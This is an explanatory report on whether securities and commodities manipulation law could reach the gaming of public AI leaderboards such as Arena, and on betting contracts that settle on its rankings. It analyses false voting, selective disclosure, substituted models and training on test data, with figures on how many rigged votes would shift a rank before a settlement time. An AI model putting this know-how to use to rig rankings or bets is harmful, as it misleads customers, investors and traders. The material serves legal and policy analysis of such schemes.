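# Applying market manipulation law to the gaming of public AI leaderboards

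## How AI leaderboards rank models and how rankings are gamed

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaderboards score models on a fixed set of test questions. The best-known one, Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), scores them by votes that anyone can cast on its website. AI companies quote their models' ranks, customers and investors read them, and some people bet on them. A higher rank is therefore worth money, and there are ways to get one without building a better model.

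Securities and commodities regulators have long fought a similar problem called market manipulation, in which a trader fakes a price that other people rely on. Whether legal tools made for prices would also fit ranks depends a good deal on how leaderboards assign ranks.

### How votes become scores

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A user enters a prompt of their choice, and the site picks two models and shows both answers without naming the models. The names appear after the user votes for the better answer. The site then picks a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes that users cast once they know the names do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, because a famous name may influence the vote. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from some ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles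 partway through.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the system, explains that users vote only for the answer they prefer because a consistent grading standard is hard to set across so many people. This keeps voting easy, but it also makes dishonest votes hard to spot, because any vote could reflect an honest preference.

A simple count of wins would mislead, because a model that had met only weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives every AI model a number, the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On Arena's scale, which follows the one used for chess ratings, the formula is:

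P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

In the scores Arena (2026) published on November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. With a 25-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 54 of every 100 battles between the two, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.536. Its 7-point lead over the second-place model corresponds to about 51 wins in 100. The top fifteen models were all within 34 points of each other, so a small distortion in a score can move a model several places.

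Arena calculates scores from votes by finding the set of scores that would make the recorded votes most likely. If there were only two models and A won 536 of 1,000 battles against B, the best-fitting gap would be 25 points. With 427 models and 9.2 million votes, as on that November list, a computer adjusts all the scores at once. A win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Because only the gaps between scores matter, a vote that lowers a close rival's score can help a model's rank as much as a vote for the model.

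Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) fitted several rating systems to part of the voting data and checked how well each predicted the rest. They found that Bradley-Terry, which Arena adopted in December 2023, could be accurate only when the models had taken part in similar numbers of comparisons. The numbers on Arena vary widely, and in November 2026 one model had 819 votes while another had 194,909. The ranking software that LMArena later released includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with few comparisons fairly, which should address at least part of this problem.

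Arena estimates each score from a sample of votes, so it prints a margin of error beside the score, a 95% confidence interval. Random error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so it takes four times as many votes to halve the margin. For a model that wins about half its battles, the margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of its votes. This rule of thumb fits Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 quite well: the margin was ±10 for a model with 4,273 votes (the rule gives 10.4), ±5 for one with 20,779 (4.7) and ±3 for one with 84,375 (2.3).

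The model with 4,273 votes ranked first at the time, with a score of 1,526. The runner-up had 1,522 ±5, so the order of the two could easily have been due to chance. Since November 2025, Arena has addressed this by showing a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. The leader's spread was 1 to 3. But the ranks themselves have no ties, so one model is always listed alone in first place.

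The margin of error accounts only for random variation in the sample of votes. Dishonest votes narrow it just as honest ones do, so a small margin doesn't show that a score is free of manipulation.

Arena also corrects for biases in the votes before it publishes scores. Voters tend to favor long answers with headings and lists, so Arena's "style control" includes length and formatting as separate factors in the Bradley-Terry fit to keep models from earning points for them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the company found two more biases in the battles it had started inside ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now adjusts for both. These corrections seem sensible, but they make an Arena score partly the operator's judgment about which preferences should count, which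 will matter in determining what an undistorted score would have been.

Static benchmarks, by contrast, are fixed sets of questions or tasks with set grading, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, or HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Chiang and colleagues grant that such tests are cheap to run and that others can repeat them. But they object that fixed questions capture little of the open-ended way people use chatbots, that many real tasks have no single right answer, and that the questions leak. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen the answers to any test posted there. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, proposed a constant stream of new prompts from real people as the remedy. This stops a model from memorizing the test, but developers can still study what the people judging the answers prefer.

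### Why a rank is worth money

The most obvious reward is publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed critique of Arena so far, describes Arena's "enormous sway" over the media, the AI industry and academic research. Even a trial run can make a model well known. In August 2025 Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was on the site under the codename "Nano Banana", and the name was still in use in October 2026, when Arena added a model called gemini-nano-banana-2.1 to its image rankings.

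A business choosing between a dozen similar models cannot easily test them all, and it has good reason to distrust the makers' own figures. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, argues that no enterprise will stake its business on systems that only their creators have evaluated. Felicis, a venture capital firm, likewise describes labs and enterprises that rely on outside evaluation when they decide what to deploy. Both statements should be treated with some caution because they come from investors in Arena, who profit if people believe them. Still, the labs act as if the claim were true, since they give Arena their unreleased models to test and pay for its evaluations.

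Benchmarks also steer funding, as Singh and colleagues note, so a lab that is raising money has a reason to want a higher rank. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out according to which company's model leads Arena's ranking on a given date. The payout depends only on the ranking, whether or not any customer hears of it.

This attention has made Arena itself valuable. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started collecting votes that April. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. It became a company in the spring of 2025 and raised $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. In September it began selling evaluations to customers that included the labs it ranks. In January 2026 it announced another $150 million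 at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026), and later that month it shortened its name from LMArena to Arena.

By the end of June, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes across all its rankings, and revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that revenue to the paid evaluation service. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

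### Four ways to game a ranking

Gaming a leaderboard means raising or lowering a published score without a matching change in what the score is meant to measure. The four main methods differ in who can use them and in what is false in each case.

A false vote is one cast to move a ranking rather than to report which answer the voter prefers. Suppose a man has bet that a certain model will finish the month in first place, and votes for it in every battle where he recognizes its style, however good the other answer is. He has to identify the model even though the answers are anonymous, and get past whatever checks Arena runs on suspicious voters. False voting is the only method open to outsiders who have no model of their own. The more honest votes a model already has, the less false votes move it. By the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, 100 extra wins against evenly matched opponents would lift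 a model with 4,273 votes by about 8 points, enough in November 2026 to close the gap between second place and first. The same 100 wins would lift a model with 84,375 votes by less than half a point. New models, which get the headlines, are therefore the easiest to move.

Selective disclosure means testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. A lab might enter ten versions under codenames and publish only the highest score under its own name. Every vote behind that score is honest, but each score is partly luck, and the highest of ten is probably too high. If the ten versions were equally good and each score had a margin of ±10, the best score would on average be about 8 points too high until later votes brought it down. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta alone in the run-up to one release.

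A substituted model is one that differs from the model released under the same name. For example, a company might enter a version tuned to be chatty and flattering, take second place with it, and then ship a plainer model to customers. The score may be an accurate measurement of the version entered, but nobody can buy that version. Singh and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, nothing guaranteed that the version on Arena's public list matched the one on sale.

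Finally, a developer can train a model on a test's questions or on other data chosen to raise its score. On a static benchmark, a lab might find the 500 questions of a coding exam online and add them, with the answers, to its training data. On Arena, where the questions keep changing, it could train on past prompts and votes to learn what Arena's voters prefer. Singh and colleagues tried a version of this by training a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data and testing it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena's prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

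Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and the study grew out of their dissatisfaction with how the site had treated one of those models, as they openly acknowledge. Their affiliation doesn't make the experiment less informative, but their account of the lab's motives and the site's favoritism calls for a little more caution.

Distinguishing gaming from ordinary improvement is much harder. A lab that reads users' complaints, fixes what annoyed them and gains 20 points has done what leaderboards are supposed to encourage. Testing several versions is also normal engineering. Arena defends its codenamed trials by saying that companies always try many variations before a release and that Arena lets the public take part. Singh and colleagues agree that private testing has legitimate uses, but they object to hiding unflattering scores.

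Training a model to please Arena's voters is the hardest case to judge. If an Arena score is meant to measure only what those voters like, the model really has improved at the thing measured, and there has been no gaming. But if people read the score as a sign of general quality, as the company's customers and investors plainly do, some of the gain is misleading. A reasonable check is to test the model on new questions or with different voters and see how much of the gain remains. Even that would not show whether anyone meant to cheat, because a lab that gathers text from most of the internet can pick up a benchmark's questions without noticing.

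The central concepts of market manipulation law include intent, artificial prices and wash trades. An artificial price does not reflect genuine supply and demand. A wash trade is a sham transaction that looks like real activity but changes no one's ownership or risk. False votes are a little like wash trades, and a score picked from ten tries is a little like an artificial price. Can these concepts define the gaming of AI leaderboards, and would legal liability deter it?

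There are three competing proposals for dealing with leaderboard gaming. The first is to treat leaderboards like financial benchmarks, the published interest rates and other figures on which contracts depend, and make rigging them an offense in its own right. The second is to rely on fraud and false advertising law, which already applies when a company deceives customers or investors about its product. The third is to leave the problem to leaderboard operators, who can change the voting system, the testing rules and the published scores without waiting for a court.

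## What market manipulation law forbids

Most US law on market manipulation comes from two statutes. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers securities, mainly stocks and bonds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. The Commodity Exchange Act covers commodities such as wheat, oil and foreign currency, along with contracts based on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. Those contracts include futures, which fix a price now for a later sale, and swaps, whose payments depend on a price, a rate or an event. The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges under either statute.

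Neither statute defines manipulation. Congress banned a few tricks by name, added some broad prohibitions, and left regulators and courts to work out the rest.

### Fake trades and fake orders

In the simplest wash trade, one person is both buyer and seller. Suppose Ana owns 1,000 shares of a small company, and the shares last sold for $10 each. She sells them at $12 from one of her accounts to another she controls under a different name. The public record now shows 1,000 shares changing hands at $12, a rise of 20%, although Ana still owns them all. A stranger who trusts the record might then buy them for $11.50 each, paying her $1,500 more than at the old price.

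Matched orders have much the same effect but involve two people. Ana enters an order to sell 1,000 shares at $12, knowing that a friend is about to enter an order to buy 1,000 at $12. The shares may really change hands, but the two arranged the price in private, and everyone else thinks it came from open bidding.

Section 9(a)(1) of the Exchange Act bans both practices when the trader's purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading in a security, or of the market for it. An investor who moves shares between two accounts for tax reasons doesn't have that purpose and commits no offense. The government doesn't have to show that the price moved, because the section forbids the false appearance itself. The Commodity Exchange Act separately bans wash sales.

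In a real case much like Ana's, Norman Minuse and Joseph Pelletier held an option in 1935 to buy 73,000 shares of Tastyeast at set prices. As Judge Swan recounted in *United States v. Minuse* (1940), they used wash sales, matched sales and dummy accounts to push the market price above their option prices so they could unload the stock.

Spoofing involves fake orders rather than fake trades. The trader offers to buy or sell, intending to cancel before anyone accepts. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten oil futures, each for 1,000 barrels, and the highest bid is $70.00 a barrel. He enters orders to buy 500 contracts at $69.99. Other traders see what looks like a surge of demand and raise their bids to $70.05. He sells his ten contracts at that price and cancels the 500. He earns an extra $500, or five cents on each of 10,000 barrels.

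In 2010 Congress banned spoofing by name on futures and swaps exchanges. The Exchange Act doesn't name spoofing, so the SEC relies on the Act's general provisions. In a 2015 speech quoted by Dolgopolov (2021), Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the false orders lead other people to trade "at prices that do not represent actual supply and demand." Honest traders cancel orders all the time too, so a spoofing case depends on what the trader intended when placing the order.

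### Real trades with a bad purpose

Open-market manipulation, in which a trader moves a price with real trades, is harder to classify. If it is unlawful at all, it is unlawful because of the trader's purpose.

Suppose Ben holds a contract that pays him $100,000 if a certain stock closes at $20 or more. Ten minutes before the close, the stock is at $19.80. Ben buys 5,000 shares from strangers at an average of $19.90, and his last purchase, at $20.00, sets the closing price. The next morning he sells the shares at $19.80. He loses $500 on the stock and collects $100,000 on the contract. The sellers received real money and Ben bore a real risk overnight, so only his reason for trading looks wrong.

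Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act covers some trading like this. It bans a series of transactions that creates "actual or apparent active trading" in a security, or that raises or lowers its price, for the purpose of getting others to buy or sell. The word "actual" means real trades count. But Ben doesn't care whether anyone else buys or sells because of his trades, since he needs only the closing price. A prosecutor would have trouble applying section 9(a)(2) to him and would probably turn to section 10(b).

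### The general ban in securities law

Section 10(b) forbids "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks SEC rules and is connected with the purchase or sale of a security. Thomas Corcoran, who spoke for its drafters before Congress in 1934, paraphrased it as "Thou shalt not devise any other cunning devices." The SEC put Section 10(b) into effect in 1942 with Rule 10b-5, which bans schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about important facts, and any practice that operates as a fraud.

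Section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The president of a Chicago brokerage had taken customers' money for accounts that didn't exist, and the customers sued the brokerage's auditors for failing to notice the fraud. The Court ruled for the auditors because the customers had accused them only of negligence. It called "manipulative" virtually a term of art, one that suggests "intentional or willful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors" by controlling prices or moving them artificially. The Court left open whether recklessness could ever be enough, but federal appeals courts have since generally accepted it in fraud cases under Rule 10b-5.

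A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished manipulation from unfairness in *Santa Fe Indus., Inc. v. Green* (1977). Santa Fe owned 95% of a lumber company and forced out the remaining shareholders at $150 a share, though they argued that the shares were worth at least $772. Santa Fe had given them the relevant information, and the Court found its conduct neither manipulative nor deceptive. The Court gave wash sales, matched orders and rigged prices as examples of manipulation, describing them as practices "intended to mislead investors by artificially affecting market activity."

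In *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), a case under a similarly worded ban for takeover bids, the U.S. Supreme Court held that conduct is "manipulative" only if it involves misrepresentation or nondisclosure. Burlington had withdrawn one bid for a gas company and replaced it with a less generous one, and a shareholder complained that this had artificially affected the stock's price. The Court worried that if judges applied their own sense of what was "unfair" or "artificial", no one could know in advance which bids were legal. Under securities law, it is therefore hard to accuse a company of manipulation if it announces exactly what it is doing, even if its actions move the price.

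### Two routes in commodities law

Congress began regulating grain futures in the 1920s, later added products such as cotton and eggs, and in 1974 extended the Commodity Exchange Act well beyond farm goods. The CFTC now has two main ways to bring a manipulation case under the Act.

The older way uses the statute's plain ban on manipulating the price of a commodity, future or swap. To give that ban a meaning, the CFTC and the courts developed a test with four parts. The CFTC must prove that:

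1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the accused caused the artificial price; and
4. the accused specifically intended to cause it.

To prove that a price was artificial, the CFTC has to show what price the legitimate forces of supply and demand would have set without the manipulation, and nobody has observed that price. Suppose wheat rises from $6.00 to $6.30 a bushel in a week when one trader buys heavily and the weather turns dry. The CFTC's expert might attribute 20 of the 30 cents to the trader, and the trader's expert would attribute all 30 to the weather. It is also unsettled which forces are legitimate. The law firm Rahman Ravelli notes that courts have also never defined the "natural law of supply and demand" in securities law. The CFTC lost *CFTC v. Wilson* in 2018 partly because it could not prove an artificial price.

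Specific intent is a further obstacle. The trader must have set out to create an artificial price, and knowing that a large purchase might move the market isn't enough. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, complained in 2010 that the agency had successfully prosecuted only one manipulation case in 35 years. The CFTC can avoid having to prove an artificial price by charging attempted manipulation, but it still has to prove specific intent.

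Congress gave the CFTC an easier route that same year. Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act copies the language of section 10(b) and applies it to swaps, futures and sales of commodities in interstate commerce. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which implements the section, forbids people to intentionally or recklessly use a fraudulent device, make a materially false or misleading statement, or engage in conduct that operates as a fraud. Recklessness here means carelessness so extreme that it is very hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

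Suppose the wheat trader had also posted a report of crop disease without checking whether it was true. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would have to show that the report was false, that it mattered to people trading wheat, and that the trader was at least reckless about its truth. It would not have to calculate what wheat would otherwise have cost or separate the report's effect on the price from the dry weather's. It could bring the case even if the price never moved. According to the law firm Foley, the CFTC used this rule in July 2026 in a settled case about an event contract, which it treated as a swap.

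The newer route requires some kind of deception, but a trader can distort a market without any. For example, a trader who openly buys most of the wheat available for delivery can charge others high prices for it without lying. The four-part test still suits such cases better. Silence is often legal too. Levin and colleagues point out that Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to reveal private information that would affect a price, and that trading on such information is usually unlawful only when the trader got or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

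### Whether purpose alone is enough

Ben made no fake trades and told no one anything false. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether someone like Ben breaks section 10(b).

In October 1985 the investor Ivan Boesky wanted to sell his large stake in Gulf & Western back to the company at $45 a share. The company would pay only the latest market price, $44.75. Boesky told a fellow trader, John Mulheren, that "it would be great if it traded at 45." Mulheren answered, "I understand." On October 17 his firm bought 75,000 shares in six minutes, and the price reached $45. Seven minutes later Boesky and another investor, Carl Icahn, sold the company 6.7 million shares at that price.

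A jury convicted Mulheren of manipulation. Prosecutors argued that an investor who trades solely to affect a price violates Rule 10b-5, even if the investor has no special duty to anyone. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the convictions in *United States v. Mulheren* (1991). The court had "misgivings" about the government's theory but assumed for the sake of argument that it was correct, and found too little evidence of intent. Boesky's remark could have been an ordinary stock tip. Mulheren's firm had bought 25,000 shares at the end, when 5,000 would have been enough to raise the price to $45, and it lost $64,406 on the day's trading.

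Ten years later the D.C. Circuit, in *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), accepted the theory that had troubled the judges in New York. Michael Markowski's brokerage had sold shares in Mountaintop, an Alaskan vodka company, to the public. For about seven months it held up the price by bidding high and buying all the shares that other people wanted to sell. When the brokerage closed, Mountaintop's share price fell about 75% in a day. Markowski and his head trader objected that their trades had involved real customers and real money, but the court upheld their punishment. In section 9(a)(2), Congress had already made some real trades illegal because of their purpose, so the court thought it reasonable for the SEC to read section 10(b) in the same way.

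The pair then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its brief in *Markowski v. SEC* (2002), the Department of Justice explained why a real trade can deceive. Investors assume that a price comes from people who want to buy or sell at that price. Someone who trades only to prop up the price makes the market "a stage-managed performance", a phrase the Department took from a 1949 SEC decision. The Department added that a secret intention often makes conduct fraudulent, as when someone sells an option while privately planning not to honor it. The Court declined to hear the case.

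The opposing worry is that purpose is hard to detect. The D.C. Circuit admitted that a manipulator can be hard to tell from an overenthusiastic investor. It cited the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross, who argued in 1991 that liability might deter useful trades. They also thought most such schemes would defeat themselves, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it back down. That is a good argument about traders who hope to profit by reselling, but it fails for Ben, whose profit comes from a separate contract. The court saw that it also failed for Markowski, who was protecting customers' confidence in his firm's other stocks.

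The law firm Willkie (2019) criticizes agencies for bringing cases over open-market trades based on intent alone. The agencies' theory is that a bid gives the market false information about the bidder's purpose. The criticism has some force, because a bid conveys a price and a quantity, and bidders don't promise to explain their reasons. Some courts have taken a middle position and required a separate deceptive act along with the real trades. The law firm Akin Gump (2008) lists acts that would qualify, including wash sales, false statements and secret agreements to have other people sell a stock short.

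A trader may have mixed motives, wanting both to own a stock and to see it rise. The law firm MoFo (2024) reads Mulheren's case as suggesting that manipulation must be the trader's only purpose. A New York trial court applied a less demanding test in *SEC v. Masri* (2007), asking whether the defendant would have made the trade without the manipulative intent.

Since then the courts have mostly moved toward the government's view. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit accepted that ordinary open-market trades can be manipulative when the trader has manipulative intent. In July 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Bill Hwang, the founder of the investment firm Archegos, of fraud and market manipulation (Chmiel 2024, *Archegos Founder Found Guilty in $36B Fraud Case*). Prosecutors had accused him of driving up stocks with enormous real positions, but also of lying to his banks,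 so the case was not only about the purpose of his trades.

The clearest example is the D.C. Circuit's *Koch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015). Donald Koch, an investment adviser, wanted his clients' accounts to look healthy at the end of each quarter. On September 30, 2009, he bought nearly 2,000 shares of a small bank, most of them in the last four minutes of trading. The stock closed at $23.50 and never traded above $20 again that year. Koch had told his broker by email to get the price "as near $25 as possible without appearing manipulative." In another bank's stock, his final orders went through seconds too late to set the closing price. The court upheld the finding of manipulation there too, because the SEC had to prove only that Koch intended to move the price, not that he succeeded.

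Part of the disagreement is about evidence. At Mulheren's criminal trial, prosecutors had to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt with one ambiguous phone call. Koch faced a regulator with a lower burden of proof, and it had his emails and recorded calls. The legal question remains open because the Supreme Court has never ruled on real trades made only to move a price. *Markowski* is also a weaker precedent now. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the SEC's reading of the law was reasonable, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, although it left earlier rulings in place. A court considering the question afresh today might still side with the SEC, but it would have to interpret the law itself.

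Traders sometimes defend themselves by arguing that the platform allowed what they did, as Avraham Eisenberg did about his trading on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), what a platform's software permits can matter, because it shapes what users expect of each other. But the court didn't think this defense excused his alleged manipulation of a token's price on other platforms.

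### What someone has to be trading

All these rules depend on a market in something. Section 9(a) applies to transactions in a security. Section 10(b) is a little looser, because the deception only has to be connected with someone's purchase or sale of a security. Section 6(c)(1) requires a similar connection with a swap, a future or a sale of a commodity. The four-part test requires a price, and a wash trade requires something a person can own or bear risk on. The concepts of intent and deception, however, can apply in any setting.

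No one buys or sells a place on Arena's leaderboard, so these statutes can cover gaming only through something that people do trade, such as an AI company's shares or an event contract on which model will rank first. A rival lab that lost first place to false votes could not sue under section 9, which allows suits only by people who bought or sold a security at a price the manipulation affected.

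Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, held an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. In December 2017 he sold dollars for rand until it fell below that level. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Glen Point's Neil Phillips Loses Bid to Undo Fraud Conviction* (2025).

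His lawyers' appeal to the Supreme Court, Hecker Fink's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), argues that the Commodity Exchange Act exempts ordinary currency trades like his. It says the Second Circuit let those trades support a conviction because they affected the option, which the Act does cover, and that the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, would not have. If the Second Circuit's approach stands, conduct outside a regulated market can be manipulation when it targets a contract inside one. Casting false votes to win a bet on a leaderboard would fit this pattern, though a vote, unlike a currency sale, is not itself a trade.

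| Rule | Conduct it forbids | Required state of mind | Must the government show an artificial price? | Market it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 9(a)(1) | Wash trades and matched orders | Purpose of creating a false appearance of trading or of the market; for matched orders, also knowledge of the opposite order | No | Securities, except government securities |
| Exchange Act section 9(a)(2) | A series of real or apparent trades that creates activity or moves a price | Purpose of getting others to buy or sell | No, but it must show active trading or a price change | Securities |
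| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation or deception connected with a purchase or sale | Intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud; most courts accept recklessness for fraud | No, under *Koch* | Securities |
| Commodity Exchange Act, four-part test | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it | Yes, except for an attempt | Commodities, futures and swaps |
| Commodity Exchange Act section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Manipulation or deception connected with a covered contract or sale | Intent or recklessness | No | Swaps, futures and commodities in interstate commerce |
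| Commodity Exchange Act bans on wash sales and spoofing | Trades without real risk; orders the trader plans to cancel | Intent to avoid real risk, or to cancel the order | No | Futures, options on commodities and swaps |

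## Betting contracts that settle on AI leaderboards

Manipulation law applies most directly to the contracts on Arena's ranking that people trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, so a prosecutor who charged someone with rigging the ranking to win a bet would not have to argue that a rank is like a price.

Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders set the price, which is a rough estimate of the odds. Someone who buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts on a model at 40 cents each pays $400 and collects $1,000 if the model finishes first. The traders who took the "No" side at 60 cents supply the other $600. Arena's leaderboard is the settlement source, the published page used to determine which side gets the money.

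### How the contracts settle

Kalshi has offered contracts based on Arena's rankings since 2024. In May of that year, it notified the CFTC of a contract on whether a Chinese company's model would outrank the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Chinese LLM competitiveness* (2024). *OpenAI vs. Google* (2024), from that November, describes a contract that depended on the gap in Arena points between the two companies' best models.

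Kalshi's monthly contract names a single model. Under the terms in *TOPMODEL*, it pays if that model is first by "Rank (UB)" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. UB stands for upper bound, the best place a model could hold given the margins of error. Arena counts the models whose score ranges lie entirely above this model's range, then adds one. Several models can therefore share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by the higher Arena score, then by the larger number of votes, then by the earlier release.

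In a close race, the payout depends mostly on the tie-break. Two models with scores like those of November's leaders, 1,526 ±10 and 1,522 ±5, would share first place by Rank (UB). Kalshi would still pay $1 on the higher-scoring model and nothing on the other because of the four-point gap.

Polymarket traders bet on which company has the best model, so a trader who backs Google wins if any eligible Google model ranks first. Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon, two hours after Kalshi, according to *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), an article from DeFi Rate, a site that tracks prediction markets. If two companies are still tied on exact scores, the rules in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* break the tie alphabetically, which puts Google ahead of xAI.

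| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader picks | One named model | A company |
| Time of the check on December 31, 2026 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Column that decides | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Arena score, number of votes, earlier release | Arena score (unrounded if necessary), alphabetical order |
| If Arena is offline at that time | Kalshi may determine the payout under its rulebook | The market waits for the first check after Arena returns |

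Both exchanges settle these contracts on Arena's text ranking without style control, the correction for length and formatting. A company whose model writes long answers full of headings therefore has a better chance of ranking well on the list that settles the bets than on the corrected one.

Other versions of the contract are open to gaming in different ways. The one in Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company's model is alone in first place at 10:00 a.m. on any day before the deadline, so someone gaming it can try every morning and has to succeed only once. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) lists a one-week contract with the same tie-breaks as Kalshi's monthly one. The contract in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena* depends on a score rather than a rank.

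The fixed settlement time matters more than any of these details. Ben, the trader in the earlier example who bought shares just before the close, needed the right stock price for only an instant. Someone who rigs votes for a Kalshi bet likewise needs the right ranking only at 10:00 a.m. on one day. Kalshi ignores any revision that Arena makes after that, so if Arena deleted a batch of false votes at 11:00, the winner would normally keep the money. Kalshi can open a review of the outcome only before it settles the contract, which it does by the following day at the latest.

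### How much people bet

From August 2025 to October 2026, Polymarket users traded about $202 million of contracts on which AI model is best, and Kalshi users traded about $12 million, according to DeFi Rate's monthly figures.

| Month | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $7.5 million | $291,000 |
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
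| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| August 2026 | $3.3 million | $155,000 |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

Polymarket peaked in December 2025, and trading has been far thinner since the summer of 2026. By November 24, the two exchanges' November markets had together drawn about $1.95 million.

Trading volume overstates how much anyone could win. It counts a contract every time it changes hands, and DeFi Rate's Kalshi figures value each contract at its full $1 even if the buyer paid 5 cents. The $97,000 in volume on Kalshi in October could represent only a few thousand dollars at risk. Kalshi's 2024 contracts also capped each trader at $25,000 per outcome. Under its later terms, $25,000 is instead an "accountability level", a threshold at which an exchange can ask a trader to explain or reduce a position.

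### A claim of rigging and a distorted chart

In March 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script to win bets on Polymarket. The post was taken down, at Arena's request according to one commenter, and only the comments survive. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, and one mentioned two separate markets. Arena disputed the story, saying that a Python script would not be enough to beat its defenses and that an attacker might not notice when the site threw out his votes.

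Another commenter pointed out that Arena had described its defenses without confirming that it had blocked these votes, even though the poster had explained the method in detail. The complaint is fair, but the poster's claim remains unproven. Even a real profit would be weak evidence that the script worked, because a bettor who backed the right company would have won the same money if Arena had discarded every vote the script cast.

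Better evidence of a distorted settlement source comes from music. In June 2026, more than 500,000 artificial streams (plays that don't come from genuine listeners) distorted a Spotify chart that a Kalshi market depended on. Kalshi had already settled the market before the chart was corrected. The same could happen with its Arena contracts, since their terms rule out later revisions.

Nobody has publicly proved who paid for the streams. A bettor is an obvious suspect, but people were buying fake streams long before anyone could bet on a chart, because a higher place brings publicity and royalties. The false plays look the same whoever bought them. The CFTC might have a manipulation case against a bettor, but if the buyer was a promoter who didn't know the Kalshi market existed, it would be very hard to describe the purchase as a scheme against traders. AI leaderboards present the same difficulty,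 because a lab has plenty of reasons besides betting to want a higher rank.

### The Santos order

In July 2026, the CFTC brought its first manipulation case over a prediction market, against former congressman George Santos. Kalshi had listed a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes what the CFTC says he did.

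Santos began buying "Yes" contracts on February 12. Early on February 22 he asked his followers on X whether to wear a serious suit or a bedazzled one to the speech. The price of "Yes" jumped within hours, and he sold everything at a profit. The next day he complained that his trip had become a nightmare, and the price fell. He then posted a video insisting that he would be there, the price recovered, and about 40 minutes later he started buying "No". On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching from an airport, and sold his "No" contracts, also at a profit.

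Kalshi noticed the trades, investigated them and referred the matter to the CFTC, according to Foley. Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stay out of CFTC-regulated markets for three years. He did not admit wrongdoing.

The order shows that the CFTC will apply Rule 180.1, its general ban on fraud and manipulation, to event contracts even when the profit is less than $20,000. It also shows that the agency can do so without a conventional insider-trading theory. Akin Gump explains that Santos was trading on his own travel plans, and a person can't misappropriate information from himself. The CFTC charged him with manipulation instead.

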